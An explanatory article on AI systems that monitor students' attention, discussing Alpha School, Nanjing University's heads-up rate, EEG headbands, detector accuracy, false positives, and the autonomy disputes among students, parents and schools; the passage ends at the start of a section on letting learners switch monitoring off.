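# AI monitoring of students' attention and cognitive state: student autonomy, parental authority and school control

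## The monitoring loop and the people who claim control over it

Attention monitoring is the use of software to infer, from sensors or behaviour, whether a learner is paying attention. Schools, universities, tutoring companies and parents use it during lessons, private study and exams. Some products also look for confusion, stress or distress. These products all try to identify a cognitive state, meaning what a learner's mind is doing at a given moment, such as attending, wandering or struggling with too much at once. Nobody can observe such a state directly, so the software relies on outward signs such as a gaze, a pause in typing or an electrical signal at the scalp. People disagree about who may collect those signs, who may see the results and who may refuse monitoring.

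Suppose a 14-year-old is doing algebra at the kitchen table on a school laptop. Software on the laptop logs every website and application she opens, records her screen, and detects when the mouse and keyboard are idle. The webcam films her continuously, and the system reviews the video for eye contact and body language. If she switches to a game, a notification appears or the laptop locks. Staff can watch the recording afterwards, and her parents can ask the school for her data.

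The girl is invented, but her laptop's functions all appear in Alpha School's *Privacy Policy*, an undated document from an American chain of private schools where AI software teaches the academic lessons in two hours a day. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, counted more than 30 Alpha campuses in Texas, some of them virtual, and found the chain's schools in 17 states. Alpha compares its recordings to the "game film" that coaches study in professional sport. The policy lets parents, but not pupils, choose whether a child's camera and microphone record at all times, only at school, or not at all.

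### The five steps of the loop

Products of this kind go through some or all of five steps: they sense, infer, respond to the learner, report to adults, and store.

Sensing means collecting raw signals, which Alpha sorts into two tiers. Website logs, screen recordings, idle time and the computer's own sound are "Basic Capabilities", which Alpha treats as the minimum it needs to teach. Webcam video and microphone audio are "Extended Capabilities", and parents get a say over them because they capture the student's surroundings. *Vision Processors*, a marketing page by the software developer AE Studio, describes more than 20 detectors that can run at the same time, including one that looks for gaming and one that checks for a face in front of the webcam. AE Studio's software compares each video frame with the one before and analyses only the frames that have changed, which cuts the number analysed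 from 30 a second to between two and five.

Inference turns those signals into a statement about the learner. It relies on a proxy measure, an observable sign that stands in for a mental state, such as a raised head for listening or eye contact for engagement. In the Focus headband from the start-up BrainCo, an electronic circuit picks up the brain's electrical activity, an algorithm scores the signal, and a program presents that score as the wearer's level of engagement (Harvard's D3, *BrainCo's FOCUS Headband*). When the result points to a lapse in attention, the system records a flag. If the student was in fact attending, the flag is a false positive, and how often false positives occur depends heavily on the method.

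The response goes to the learner, usually within seconds. Alpha's laptops lock or show a notification. The Paris School of Business used a program called Nestor in its remote classes for adult students. According to EdTech Magazine's *Biometric Tech Can Track How Well Students Are Paying Attention* (2018), Nestor alerted students when their interest began to fade and generated quizzes for them.

Reporting passes the system's inference about a student to someone else. Quartz reported that BrainCo's headband sends its readings to teachers' computers or a mobile app, and that a light on the device glows red, yellow or blue according to the wearer's engagement. BrainCo has said that teachers see only the class average during lessons, but the light on each child's forehead shows that child's engagement level to anyone in the room. An adult can also relay the report to the student. Bou-Saba, a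 researcher whose classroom camera project Inside Higher Ed covered, wanted the device to save clips of five to ten seconds so that an instructor could tell a student, "here you are not looking".

Alpha keeps some academic records indefinitely and deletes or anonymises others at set times, from a pupil's departure to four or five years later. It keeps camera and microphone recordings for a shorter period, which its policy does not specify. Storing recordings can also expose them to more people. *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, by the campaign group Privacy International, summarises a report by the news site 404 Media that videos of Alpha students were in an online folder open to anyone with the link. In a statement accompanying WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), Alpha "strongly disputes" the media report, including its allegations about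 student privacy.

The steps form a loop because students react, and the sensors pick up the reaction. A student who refocuses because of a prompt looks much the same on camera as one who was never distracted. So does a student who has learned to keep her eyes on the screen while thinking about something else.

### Products in use

Five kinds of product account for most of the monitoring at issue, and the age of the people they monitor differs a good deal.

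- Classroom cameras count faces and classify posture. Nanjing University reportedly put them into 113 rooms in the summer of 2026, in a system that cost 31 million yuan, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). The students there are adults.
- Webcam checks in online courses, such as Nestor, track eye movements and facial expressions through the student's own laptop.
- EEG headbands (EEG is electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head) estimate concentration. The Independent's *Chinese schools scanning children's brains to see if they are concentrating* describes a trial with 10,000 pupils aged 10 to 17.
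- Activity logs come as a by-product of tutoring software. Platforms such as DreamBox and Lexia Core5 gather behavioural data to adapt their lessons and pass it to vendors, writes Clarke (2026), who gives the keystroke patterns of eight-year-olds as an example.
- Text scanning searches what pupils write and look up on school accounts and devices. Districts can edit the vendor's standard list of keywords and blocked websites, as the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, points out.

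Exam proctoring by webcam and software uses much of the same equipment to look for cheating. Chugh (2026), in *AI wearables are entering classrooms*, expects watches and other wearable devices to estimate stress or attention and alert teachers to students who might need help.

### Why attention differs from attendance and grades

China Digital Times lists the figures from a screenshot of Nanjing University's system: 159 students expected, 95 present, an attendance rate of 59.75% and, next to it, a "heads-up" rate of 92.63%. Side by side, the two percentages can make attention seem like just another of the records schools have always kept. The heads-up rate fits 88 raised heads among the 95 people in the room, so, like attendance, it is a count of something visible.

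The trouble is that readers take the score as a measure of attention, which is harder to verify than attendance or the quality of a student's work. A student wrongly marked absent can call on witnesses, and a second examiner can reread graded work. The blogger Ye Kefei, in an article translated by China Digital Times, described one student bent over a textbook in concentration and another with head up and thoughts elsewhere. The camera scores the second student higher. Because the score is a claim about what went on in a student's mind, a student who objects to it has little to offer except her own word.

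Even a correct flag leaves out most of what a teacher would want to know. In *Wearable brain monitor promises to aid distracted students*, Professor Sharples told Pells that a detected lapse "says nothing about why the student isn't paying attention". Boredom, hunger, grief and an interesting idea can all look the same from outside.

### The parties and what each wants

Students want to learn and to pass, and some may welcome a prompt to refocus. They also have an interest in thinking without being watched. The legal scholar Citron (2024) describes that interest as intimate privacy, and argues that surveillance makes children less willing to try out unusual ideas and damages their relationships with teachers.

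Vendors appeal to parents' desire for their children to do well. Quartz, for example, describes the BrainCo headband as aimed at "Tiger" mothers and fathers. But not all parents support monitoring. In *Sound the Alarm* (2026), the National Parents Union, an American parents' group, tells families to question school boards about contracts and data privacy, and to fight for budgets that put "counselors over cameras".

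Schools want order, safety, honest examinations and some evidence of whether the teaching works. An education official in the Chinese district where one primary school tried the headbands said they had improved the mood in class and helped teachers analyse their lessons, the South China Morning Post reported. American districts that scan pupils' text say they want to prevent self-harm and cyberbullying.

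Vendors want customers, and often data as well. BrainCo's founder, Bicheng Han, said the goal for the company's first 20,000 headbands was to "capture data from 1.2 million people", according to NextShark's *American Startup Has Used Brain-Reading Headbands on 10,000 Chinese Students So Far*. The same people can also have a stake in both the vendor and the school. When Alpha applied to run publicly funded charter schools, at least two state boards objected that its co-founder MacKenzie Price and her husband would sit on the charter's board while the school paid their companies for the learning platform, The Texas Tribune found. The couple acknowledged the conflict of interest and promised to correct it. Price says that Alpha shares student data only with parents, as Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* reports, but Alpha School's policy also lists affiliates,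 service providers and vendors as recipients.

### Three conflicts

Monitoring involves at least three disputes, with different people on each side, though public argument tends to treat them as a single dispute between privacy and supervision.

One conflict is between parent and child. The 14-year-old at the kitchen table wants the camera off and her parents want it on. The school may have no strong view, or may just carry out the parents' choice. The dispute is over how far the parents' right to decide for her extends, and whether her objection should count.

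Another conflict is between school and family, and here parent and child may well be on the same side. In Britain, the company STEER Education sells a tool that tracks pupils' social and emotional development over several years. Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* reports that parents complained of profiling without consent, and that the data protection regulator found STEER and the schools using the tool likely to be in breach of the law. In the 2019 Chinese headband case, accounts conflict. The district official said that parents knew about the devices and had not objected. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* reports that the parents asked for the trial to end because they were concerned about their children's privacy and well-being.

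Monitoring by schools can intrude on family life, and monitoring by parents can disrupt lessons. During the pandemic, teachers could see pupils' screens in their homes, where a privacy expert told Education Week that monitoring feels "much more invasive and creepier" (*Teachers Are Watching Students’ Screens During Remote Learning*, 2021). In 2024, Education Week reported that parents were checking their children's laptops remotely and messaging them during lessons, and that nearly three-quarters of educators said this caused distractions at least monthly.

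The remaining conflict is between an institution and an adult student, as at Nanjing University, and parents have no standing in it. Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that after the screenshot spread, the university stated on 4 November 2026 that its system no longer counted heads-up rates, denied any link between attendance and course grades, and said that it did not collect facial data or run facial recognition without authorisation. Caixin also found similar systems at several other universities. Elsewhere, adult students have gone to court over proctoring. Privacy International cites a French court that suspended the TestWe program after University of Paris 8 students sued, and an American federal court that held a compulsory scan of a Cleveland State University student's room unconstitutional.

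Most of the direct experiments on monitoring recruited adults, but the argument over parental authority concerns minors, so the difference matters when reading the evidence.

### The terms of the dispute

Parental authority is the right and duty of parents to decide for a child, and people usually justify it by the child's own interests. Those interests include two kinds of autonomy that can conflict. Present autonomy is a student's ability to direct her own thought, study and privacy now, for example by looking out of the window for five minutes or doing the hard problem last. Future autonomy is the ability to live a self-directed life as an adult, which upbringing is supposed to develop. A parent who turns on the webcam may argue that a little less autonomy tonight will give the daughter more at 25, but she may answer that nobody learns to manage her own attention while a machine does it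 for her.

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. Locking a student's laptop so that she finishes her algebra is paternalistic. Proctoring an exam is mostly not, because it protects other candidates and the value of the qualification. Dignity, a different concern, is a person's standing as someone whom others must not treat merely as a thing to measure and manage. Someone could object to a monitoring system on that ground even if it were accurate, gentle and good for grades.

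Parental consent is a parent's permission on a child's behalf. Assent is the child's own agreement, which adults can ask for even where the law requires only the parent's signature. Sixth Tone reported that Chinese education authorities said the primary pupils had "willingly" worn the headbands with their parents' consent. But wearing a device without complaint does not amount to assent, which requires that someone explain the device to the child and be willing to accept a refusal.

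The principle of evolving capacities holds that adults' right to decide for a child shrinks as the child's understanding grows. It sets no fixed age, so a 16-year-old's refusal carries more weight than a seven-year-old's, but neither is decisive and neither can be ignored. Products handle this differently. STEER told critics that it collects pupils' tracking data over several years to hand it to them at 16 as "an asset they own". Alpha's policy leaves the choice about the camera to parents and sets no age at which that choice passes to the pupil.

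## How software infers attention and cognitive state

People who argue over who may turn the camera on assume that its footage can reveal something about attention. The software takes several steps to get from sensor data to a flag, and each step can introduce errors.

Most of the research concerns mind wandering, when attention drifts from a task to unrelated thoughts. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies and compares 13 detection models on 14 datasets. It puts mind wandering at roughly 30% of study time and links it to about 7% of the variation in learning outcomes, so even a perfect detector would leave most of that variation unexplained.

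### From signal to flag

Software infers attention and cognitive state from recorded data. A webcam supplies video of the face, from which software can estimate gaze direction, head tilt and facial expression. A laboratory eye tracker measures gaze far better; the one Bodonhelyi and colleagues used for their dataset recorded eye position 1,000 times a second. An EEG headset records voltages at the scalp. A learning platform needs no extra sensor because it already logs clicks, pauses and answer times, and text scanners analyse what the pupil types. Technical University of Munich's *Artificial intelligence in classroom management* (2026), which summarises a review of 104 studies, lists gaze direction, head pose and facial expression as the signs that classroom systems use for attention and engagement. Only 29% of those studies reported an approach that works in real time.

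Software then reduces the recording to features, which are numbers that might be related to attention. For the eyes, these include how long the gaze rests on one spot, how often it jumps and how wide the pupil is. For the face, they include head angles and "action units", which are small muscle movements such as lowering a brow. On a learning platform, an answer that arrives two seconds after a long question might suggest guessing, while five minutes of silence might suggest deep thought or that the student has left the desk. The keyword lists used in text scanning are a cruder kind of feature, so an essay on *Macbeth* could be flagged as a threat. In a study at a German university, where participants watched a one-hour lecture, each 30 seconds of recording yielded 804 facial features, 155 gaze features and 108 from heart and skin sensors.

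Newer systems let a neural network choose the features. *ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banaerjee and Biswas, 2025) feeds a close crop of the learner's face to one part of its network and the whole video frame to another. *Context Matters* (2026) describes a classroom method in which one AI model turns two minutes of video into a list of a student's actions and another infers engagement from the sequence. Two minutes of actions might distinguish note-taking from dozing, which a single image of a bent head can't do.

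The next and hardest step is to label examples of inattention for the program to learn from, because no known behaviour or brain signal identifies mind wandering with certainty. Researchers therefore ask the learners. With thought probes, they interrupt at intervals to ask whether the learner's mind was on the task. In the "self-caught" method, learners press a key whenever they notice that they have drifted. Probes break the concentration they are meant to measure, and self-catching misses lapses that learners don't notice. Neither method shows when a lapse began, so researchers usually label a fixed stretch of recording before the response, such as the ten seconds before a key press. If the learner drifted off five seconds before pressing the key, half of that stretch is mislabelled.

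Studies of "engagement" often rely on observers rather than students' own reports. The observers watch the students, in person or on video, and rate each one. This avoids interrupting the students, but an observer sees the same raised head and blank expression as the camera. A program trained on these ratings can agree closely with the observers while repeating their mistakes about what students were thinking. The meaning of a vendor's accuracy figure for engagement therefore depends on whether the software was compared with students' own reports or with observers' impressions.

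A classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of features go with which label. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. In the benchmark by Bodonhelyi and colleagues, simple models like this often matched or beat neural networks, probably because the datasets are small. Someone must then choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software flags scores above it. A lower threshold catches more lapses but also wrongly flags more students who were attending.

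### The EEG engagement index

Some measures skip the labels and the training. The best-known example for brain signals is the engagement index, which divides the power of fast brain rhythms by the power of slower ones:

engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Theta covers roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 30. Beta activity tends to go with alertness, while alpha and theta tend to increase with relaxation and drowsiness, so a high index suggests an alert brain.

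Used carefully, the index can show whether a person sitting still has become more or less alert over the past ten minutes. But it can also fall while a student is concentrating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student has an alpha power of 10 units, theta of 10 and beta of 8, for an index of 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. She then closes her eyes to picture a geometry problem. Closing the eyes usually raises alpha. If hers doubles to 20, her index falls by a third to 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27, even though she is thinking only about geometry. Hard mental work can also raise theta, which lowers the index, and clenching the jaw produces electrical activity in the beta range, which raises it.

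The index also does not show what the person is engaged with. In one of the benchmark's EEG datasets, participants either concentrated on a video lesson or planned their own future while the video played. Planning takes effort, so there is no strong reason to expect an index of alertness to distinguish the two.

The EEG equipment used in schools adds practical problems. García-Monge, Rodríguez-Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Electroencephalography in naturalistic and semi-naturalistic educational contexts*, reviewed 76 studies that used portable EEG in classroom-like settings, most of them with university students. Blinking, speaking and moving the head all disturb the signal. Removing this noise takes several channels, and most of the studies used low-cost headsets with fewer than 15. Of the studies on attention or engagement, 54% took their measure straight from the algorithm in the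 headset's own app. García-Monge and colleagues worry about basing teaching decisions on such opaque commercial algorithms. A study that adopts the manufacturer's attention score can show that the score went up or down, but not that it measures attention. A school has the same problem if it uses a headband like BrainCo's that provides only a finished score.

### Nanjing University's heads-up rate

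The "heads-up rate" (抬头率) in Nanjing University's screenshot is a simple proxy for attention. Software may well tell a raised head from a lowered one accurately, but anyone reading the percentage has to infer from it how attentive students are.

The row over the system in November 2026 began when the university notified its adult students that it would use the upgraded classrooms to record attendance in certain teachers' courses for one week. The screenshot then spread online. According to China Digital Times, its images show a lecture hall with empty front rows, most students sitting towards the back and middle, and many with computers open. Students in that setting could be looking down for many reasons. Some teachers added to the alarm, including one who told a class that attendance figures from the system would directly affect students' coursework marks and might even cancel their exam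 results.

According to *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), a report from the news site The Paper, the tender's technical requirements for the 113 classrooms, all on the Xianlin campus, included face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and calculation of the heads-up rate. The word "face" appears eight times in the requirements and "heads-up rate" three times, according to *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (时代周报, 2026), a commentary in the newspaper Time Weekly. The purchase included 115 media units with these algorithms built in, at 7,000 yuan each.

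Some students complained to the media that the university had never asked for their consent. They feared that the university and a technology company might hold their facial data. Others said that tracking raised heads made them uncomfortable even if the system never identified anyone.

In its reply of 4 November, which 中国科技网's *南京大学发布情况说明* (2026) reprints in full, the university disputed where the screenshot came from. It said the image was one person's screen capture from online teaching supervision at the Suzhou campus in May, so it could not show the Xianlin classrooms, where installation took place in the summer. If that is right, the picture was misattributed, but the university was already counting raised heads on another campus months earlier. The university said it dropped the count because ways of learning in class have become more varied. In giving that reason, it came close to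 conceding the critics' main point, since the reason implies that a student with a lowered head may be learning.

A commentary in 时代周报 asked why the university bought face recognition and heads-up rate functions if it does not use them. It also objected that, if the functions are merely switched off, no document establishes who controls the switch. The second complaint seems to me more serious for students, because equipment that can calculate the rate remains in the rooms whatever the current policy.

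Another university with such a system credited it with a 14% rise in "student attention", according to *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, a commentary by 何 (2026) for the business news outlet Yicai. Nothing in the claim indicates that anyone measured attention. If the figure came from cameras, students may have raised their heads more often because they knew the university was counting.

### Accuracy on familiar people and on new ones

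Detectors trained on thought probes are at least designed to measure the mental state itself. Their accuracy depends heavily on whether the training data included the people in the test.

Detectors are usually judged by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment of mind wandering than to a randomly chosen moment of attention. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The table gives results that Bodonhelyi and colleagues report. The first row is the original study's figure, and the others come from their own tests, in which nobody appeared in both the training and test data. For each dataset, the table shows the model that did best on their main measure.

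| Signal | Setting | People in dataset | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Video lessons, laboratory | 14 | Same people | 87.6% |
| EEG | Video lessons, laboratory | 14 | New people | 59.1% |
| EEG | Live university lectures | 15 | New people | 54.6% |
| Laboratory eye tracker | Video lessons, laboratory | 43 | New people | 67.5% |
| Webcam, eye movements | Story task, at home | 47 | New people | 62.2% |
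| Webcam, eye movements | Reading, at home | 111 | New people | 50.6% |
| Webcam, face | Reading, laboratory | 94 | New people | 60.0% |
| Webcam, face | Online lecture, at home | 10 | New people | 55.5% |

The first two rows use the same EEG recordings. The fall from 87.6% to 59.1% means that most of what the original program had learned was specific to those 14 people. The higher figure measures how well software can recognise a lapse in someone whose earlier lapses it was trained on. A school could try to reach it by training a separate detector for every pupil, but it would have to interrupt each pupil with thought probes to collect enough examples.

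One EEG dataset is an exception, with an AUC of 89.1% on new people. Its participants were doing a standard laboratory test of sustained attention, which is much more uniform than a lesson. The dataset also has only 12 people, and a tenth of 12 is one or two, so I would not put much weight on that result.

The live lectures are the closest thing in the benchmark to ordinary teaching. The researchers who collected the recordings could not beat chance on new people. Bodonhelyi and colleagues did better, with an F1 score of 53.7%, which they call "meaningful predictive capability" because it is well above what random guessing would score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right (here 40.7%), and recall, the share of lapses that the program catches (here 78.6%).

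That seems generous, because the published figures imply that the program flagged about 69% of all the moments it examined, including about 63% of those when the student was attending. Flagging every moment would have given an F1 of about 52%. Detectors in this field can get high F1 scores by flagging very freely, so precision and recall are worth checking separately wherever a study reports them.

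Performance usually drops when these programs move from the laboratory to everyday settings. In *From the Lab to the Wild*, Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues (2024) trained a program to detect lapses of attention in webcam video of 135 American students reading in a laboratory, and it reached an F1 of 45.9%. They then applied a program trained on the laboratory data to 15 Korean students watching a lecture at home, and it reached 35.2%. Lapses made up between a fifth and a quarter of the home data, so flagging everything as a lapse would have scored between 33% and 39%.

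Evidence on schoolchildren is thinner. None of the 14 datasets in the benchmark is described as including school pupils. Bühler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a program analysed children's faces through webcams, without storing the video, while they used tutoring software in class. It reached an F1 of 41.4%, against 47.8% for adults and students reading in a laboratory. In the same classroom setting, eye trackers reached F1 scores of 45% to 49%, against about 30% for a simpler set of facial features. Few schools have eye trackers, though, while most laptops have a webcam.

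Adding more sensors has not reliably improved results. In the German lecture study, combining face, gaze, heart and skin data gave the best results. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested the same recordings with a different split of participants, the combination did no better than single signals.

A more promising idea is to look at what happens after a lapse. Readers who notice that they have drifted often reread about nine seconds of text. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained on the seconds after a learner's report instead of the seconds before, the F1 score for their eye-tracking data rose from 66.3% to 77.3%. Such a system would recognise a lapse only after the learner had recovered from it, so it would be more useful for suggesting review questions than for prompting learners to refocus. The experiment also can't rule out that the program picked up signs of the learner answering a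 probe or pressing the key, which would not exist in ordinary study.

### Faces, and the people software misreads

Webcam detectors often borrow from software built to recognize emotion. Bühler and colleagues took a network trained to sort photographs of faces by emotional expression and reused its internal features to look for mind wandering. They found that these features mostly encode the areas around the eyes and mouth.

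Psychologists still dispute whether emotional expressions mean the same thing across cultures, and Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it harder to use such features on different populations. Their experiment can't settle the question because the American and Korean students differed in country, task and surroundings, and any of the three could explain the weaker result at home.

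A mind-wandering detector can work without universal expressions if people in the training group tend to move their faces in a certain way when their thoughts drift. The modest accuracy on new people suggests that such a tendency exists but is weak. It also means that the detector has learned a group pattern, which may not hold at all for a student whose face moves differently. The EU's AI Act also prohibits most uses of emotion inference in education.

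So which students does the software misread? For the groups that matter most, the research has mostly not measured it:

- *Neurodivergent students.* Bodonhelyi and colleagues excluded neurodivergent participants from two of the webcam datasets to keep the comparison consistent. They describe the lack of data on such learners as a significant bottleneck, and cite one study in which models fitted to individual learners, neurodivergent learners among them, were more accurate.
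- *Disabled students.* The new eye-tracking dataset includes only people with normal or corrected vision, and García-Monge and colleagues left out EEG studies of students outside the mainstream population. A pupil with a tic, an involuntary eye movement or a head that rests at an angle could trigger flags all day.
- *Students with darker skin.* The benchmark reports accuracy by dataset, with no breakdown by skin tone. Face-analysis software has made more errors on darker skin in other uses, such as guessing a person's gender, and a webcam detector has to find the face before it can do anything else.

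Bühler and colleagues checked whether their models treated men and women alike, which most studies do not do. But the missing groups overlap with the pupils adults are most likely to want to monitor. Researchers have linked frequent mind wandering to traits of ADHD, for instance, so a school might well use an attention detector on pupils with ADHD with little idea how accurate it is for them.

### How many flags are right

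If a vendor says its detector is 80% accurate, the share of its flags that are correct is usually not 80%, because that share also depends on how often students actually lapse.

In a hypothetical 45-minute lesson, software checks a student's attention once a minute. Her attention has lapsed at 9 of the 45 checks (20%), and she is attentive at the other 36. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of lapses, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it does not flag 80% of attentive moments.

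- It flags 80% of the 9 lapses, which gives 7.2 correct flags.
- It also flags 20% of the 36 attentive moments, which gives 7.2 false positives.

So a teacher sees about 7 correct flags and 7 false ones. The detector is right about most attentive moments, but false flags are still as common as correct ones because there are four times as many attentive moments as inattentive ones.

Changing the threshold shifts the balance but doesn't remove the problem. Each row below uses the same lesson and student, and the numbers are again invented.

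| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False positives | Missed lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Loose | 95% | 50% | 8.6 | 18 | 0.5 |

With the strict setting, about 7 flags in 10 are right, but the software misses half the lapses. With the loose setting, it catches nearly all of them, but two out of three flags are wrong. The better setting depends on what a flag triggers. A small on-screen prompt does much less harm to an attentive student than a report to her parents, so a single threshold can hardly suit both purposes.

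Real detectors do worse than the invented one. The published results for the webcam that filmed students' faces during an online lecture at home imply a sensitivity of about 54% and a specificity of about 67%. In the same 45-minute lesson, that detector would raise about 5 correct flags and 12 false ones. The laboratory eye tracker would raise 6 or 7 correct flags and 15 false ones, and the EEG detector from the live lectures about 7 correct and 23 false. These estimates assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when lapses are rarer than in the experiments, which is only roughly true. Bodonhelyi and colleagues warn that current false positive rates could lead to needless interruptions and frustrate learners.

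The share of flags that are false also depends on how often the student lapses. The invented detector catches 80% of lapses and correctly leaves 80% of attentive checks unflagged. With this detector, a very attentive pupil who lapses in only 5% of checks gets about 2 correct flags and between 8 and 9 false ones. A classmate who lapses in 40% of checks gets about 14 correct flags and 5 false ones. If both object to their flags, the attentive pupil has a much stronger case, but their flags look the same on a teacher's dashboard.

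Software could filter out most one-off mistakes by waiting for two flags in a row before reacting. That doesn't help a student who is flagged for how she habitually sits or for looking away from the screen to think, because the same habit will set off the detector again at the next check.

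## What the system does to the learner after a flag

The harm from a false flag depends on what the software does next. If it only shows a small signal on the student's screen, a mistake does her little harm. A harsher response could make her spend half an evening repeating work she did properly the first time.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What happens | What the learner still controls |
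|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | A signal changes on her own screen | Everything, including whether to take any notice |
| Dismissible prompt | A message or question appears, and she can close it or answer it | The pace and order of her work, after a short interruption |
| Pause | The lesson stops until the sensor detects attention again | Her finished work, and when to restart if the sensor is working |
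| Forced rewind | The lesson jumps back and she repeats part of it | Whether to carry on |
| Lockout | The device or the course closes | Whether to comply or to ask someone to reopen it |
| Penalty | The flag counts towards a score or a mark | Nothing at the time, though she may be able to contest it later |

The biggest increase in severity is between a pause and a rewind. A mistaken flag that leads to a pause or a milder response wastes some seconds and irritates the student, but a rewind makes her lose work she has already done. The details of a response also matter within a row. A bell that rings until the webcam finds a face looks like a prompt, but the student can't click it away and has to show her face to stop it.

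Products often combine several responses, as Alpha School does with its notifications and laptop locks. Researchers have mostly tested the milder ones.

### Prompts during the lesson

*Gaze tutor* (D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, 2012) reports an early test of a biology tutor with an eye tracker. The tutor was an animated character that explained topics aloud while pictures appeared. If a student looked away from the character and the pictures for five seconds, the tutor stopped mid-sentence, made a remark such as "I'm over here you know", and began the sentence again. The test compared this version with one that did not respond to gaze, using 48 undergraduates and four topics.

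The remarks brought students' eyes back to the screen. They also improved learning on questions that required deep reasoning, but only for students with high academic aptitude. They made little difference to motivation or to how engaged students said they were. The five-second rule was crude, since a student who closed her eyes to listen would have triggered it.

A later experiment tested whether the timing of a prompt matters. In *Zone out no more* (2017), D'Mello, Mills and colleagues asked 104 undergraduates to read a rather dull 57-page text about the surface tension of liquids. Each time a reader turned a page, software used her eye movements to estimate how likely it was that her mind had wandered. The higher the estimate, the more likely she was to get a multiple-choice question about the page. If she answered wrongly, the software suggested rereading and asked a second question. She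 could then move on, whatever her answer. On earlier readers, the detector had caught about 72% of lapses and wrongly flagged about 35% of pages read attentively.

Questions help people remember a text even without careful timing. D'Mello and colleagues therefore paired each reader whose questions were triggered by eye tracking with another who got questions on the same pages, whether or not the second reader's mind had wandered. On test questions that neither group had seen before, the first group scored 57.6% and the second 58.1%, so eye tracking gave no overall benefit.

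D'Mello and colleagues then sorted the pages by how much each partner had probably drifted. On pages where only the control reader had drifted, the group with detector-timed questions scored 64% against 49%, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. On pages where only the reader with detector-timed questions had drifted, the control group led by about three points, which was not statistically significant. If the first result only meant that attentive readers remember more, the two leads should have been similar. They take the asymmetry as evidence that well-timed questions repaired some of the damage from drifting.

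That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on one significant comparison out of four, made after the overall comparison had shown no difference. On this evidence, a teacher could probably get much the same benefit without an eye tracker by placing questions at fixed points in the text.

The questions also changed how people read. Some participants said they paid closer attention once they expected to be quizzed. Others began to skim for keywords likely to come up, the opposite of what the designers wanted.

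The largest of these tests with school pupils took place in ordinary biology classes at a public high school in the American Midwest. In *Breaking out of the Lab* (2021), Hutt, Krasich and colleagues used eye trackers that cost about $100 each and a biology tutor called Guru. They first interviewed 25 students about what brings their attention back, and 36% mentioned hearing a teacher say their name. Parents gave written consent for the two main studies, and the pupils gave written assent.

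Hutt and colleagues knew their detector was only moderately accurate, so they wanted prompts that would "fail soft", meaning that a mistaken one should do little harm. Guru either repeated the point it had just made or asked a question about it, sometimes using the pupil's name. It finished its sentence first, never interrupted a pupil who was typing, and left at least 90 seconds between prompts.

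In the first study, with 103 pupils in their final year, the estimated likelihood of mind wandering averaged 0.60 in the ten seconds before a prompt and 0.10 in the ten seconds after. But the same detector triggered the prompts and measured their effect. Guru tended to send a prompt when the estimate was high, and unusually high readings tend to fall anyway. The study had no usable comparison group to show how much the estimate would have fallen without a prompt.

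The second study did have control groups. Hutt and colleagues randomly assigned 184 pupils in the first two years of high school (usually ages 14 to 16) to three groups. The detector prompted 107 of them, 41 received prompts at times unrelated to their gaze, and 36 received none. Scores on a test straight after each session did not differ between the groups. Three weeks later, the pupils filled in missing words in summaries of each topic. Only those who had known little at the start and had received exactly one prompt in a session remembered more than similar pupils in both control groups.

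The comparison between pupils who received exactly one prompt and the control groups is weak because the number of prompts wasn't random. The study assigned pupils to groups at random, but within the detector group, the number of prompts depended largely on how much a pupil's mind seemed to wander. Pupils who received one prompt probably drifted only occasionally, while the control groups also included pupils who drifted constantly. Hutt and colleagues adjusted for prior knowledge and time spent, but that doesn't restore the random assignment. They also excluded the 155 of 327 detector-group sessions in which no prompt occurred. Settling the matter would require assigning the number of prompts at random.

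The pupils' own reports of mind wandering are somewhat better evidence that the prompts helped. On a six-point scale, they averaged 4.1 with no prompts, 3.4 with one prompt and 3.7 with several. Pupils who got several prompts were presumably more prone to mind wandering, yet they still reported less of it than the unprompted group. Prompts had no significant effect on how interested or pressured pupils said they felt, so this gentle approach seems to have done no obvious harm.

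The most academically able undergraduates gained in the 2012 tutoring trial, while the pupils who knew least at the start gained in the 2021 trial. A school that bought such a system would have little basis for predicting which of its pupils would benefit.

### Waiting until the lesson is over

A system can also avoid interrupting the lesson and use the data later. Li and Liao (2025), in *Can I catch up later?*, argue that pop-up quizzes, screen flashes and warnings can distract learners and break up the lesson. Their system uses eye tracking to identify the parts of a video the learner missed and replays them later.

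*AttentiveLearn* (2026) describes a three-week trial of virtual reality lectures in which gaze data shaped the quiz each participant received after the lecture. Most participants felt that the system did not change the lecture itself, but three said they had tried harder to concentrate in later weeks because they expected the quizzes.

A related experiment with 32 people suggests that delayed help can save time. D'Mello and colleagues describe a phone app, AttentiveReview, that estimated each learner's heart rate through the phone's camera and selected for review the lecture that had seemed hardest. People who reviewed only that lecture learned about as much as people who reviewed everything, and spent 66.7% less time reviewing. D'Mello and colleagues doubt that the app has much to do with attention, because it estimates difficulty.

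Responding after the lesson also makes a false flag less harmful, because the student gets a replay or quiz question she didn't need instead of being interrupted while she is concentrating. But a student who gets lost in the fifth minute stays lost until the end.

### When learners could switch the monitor off

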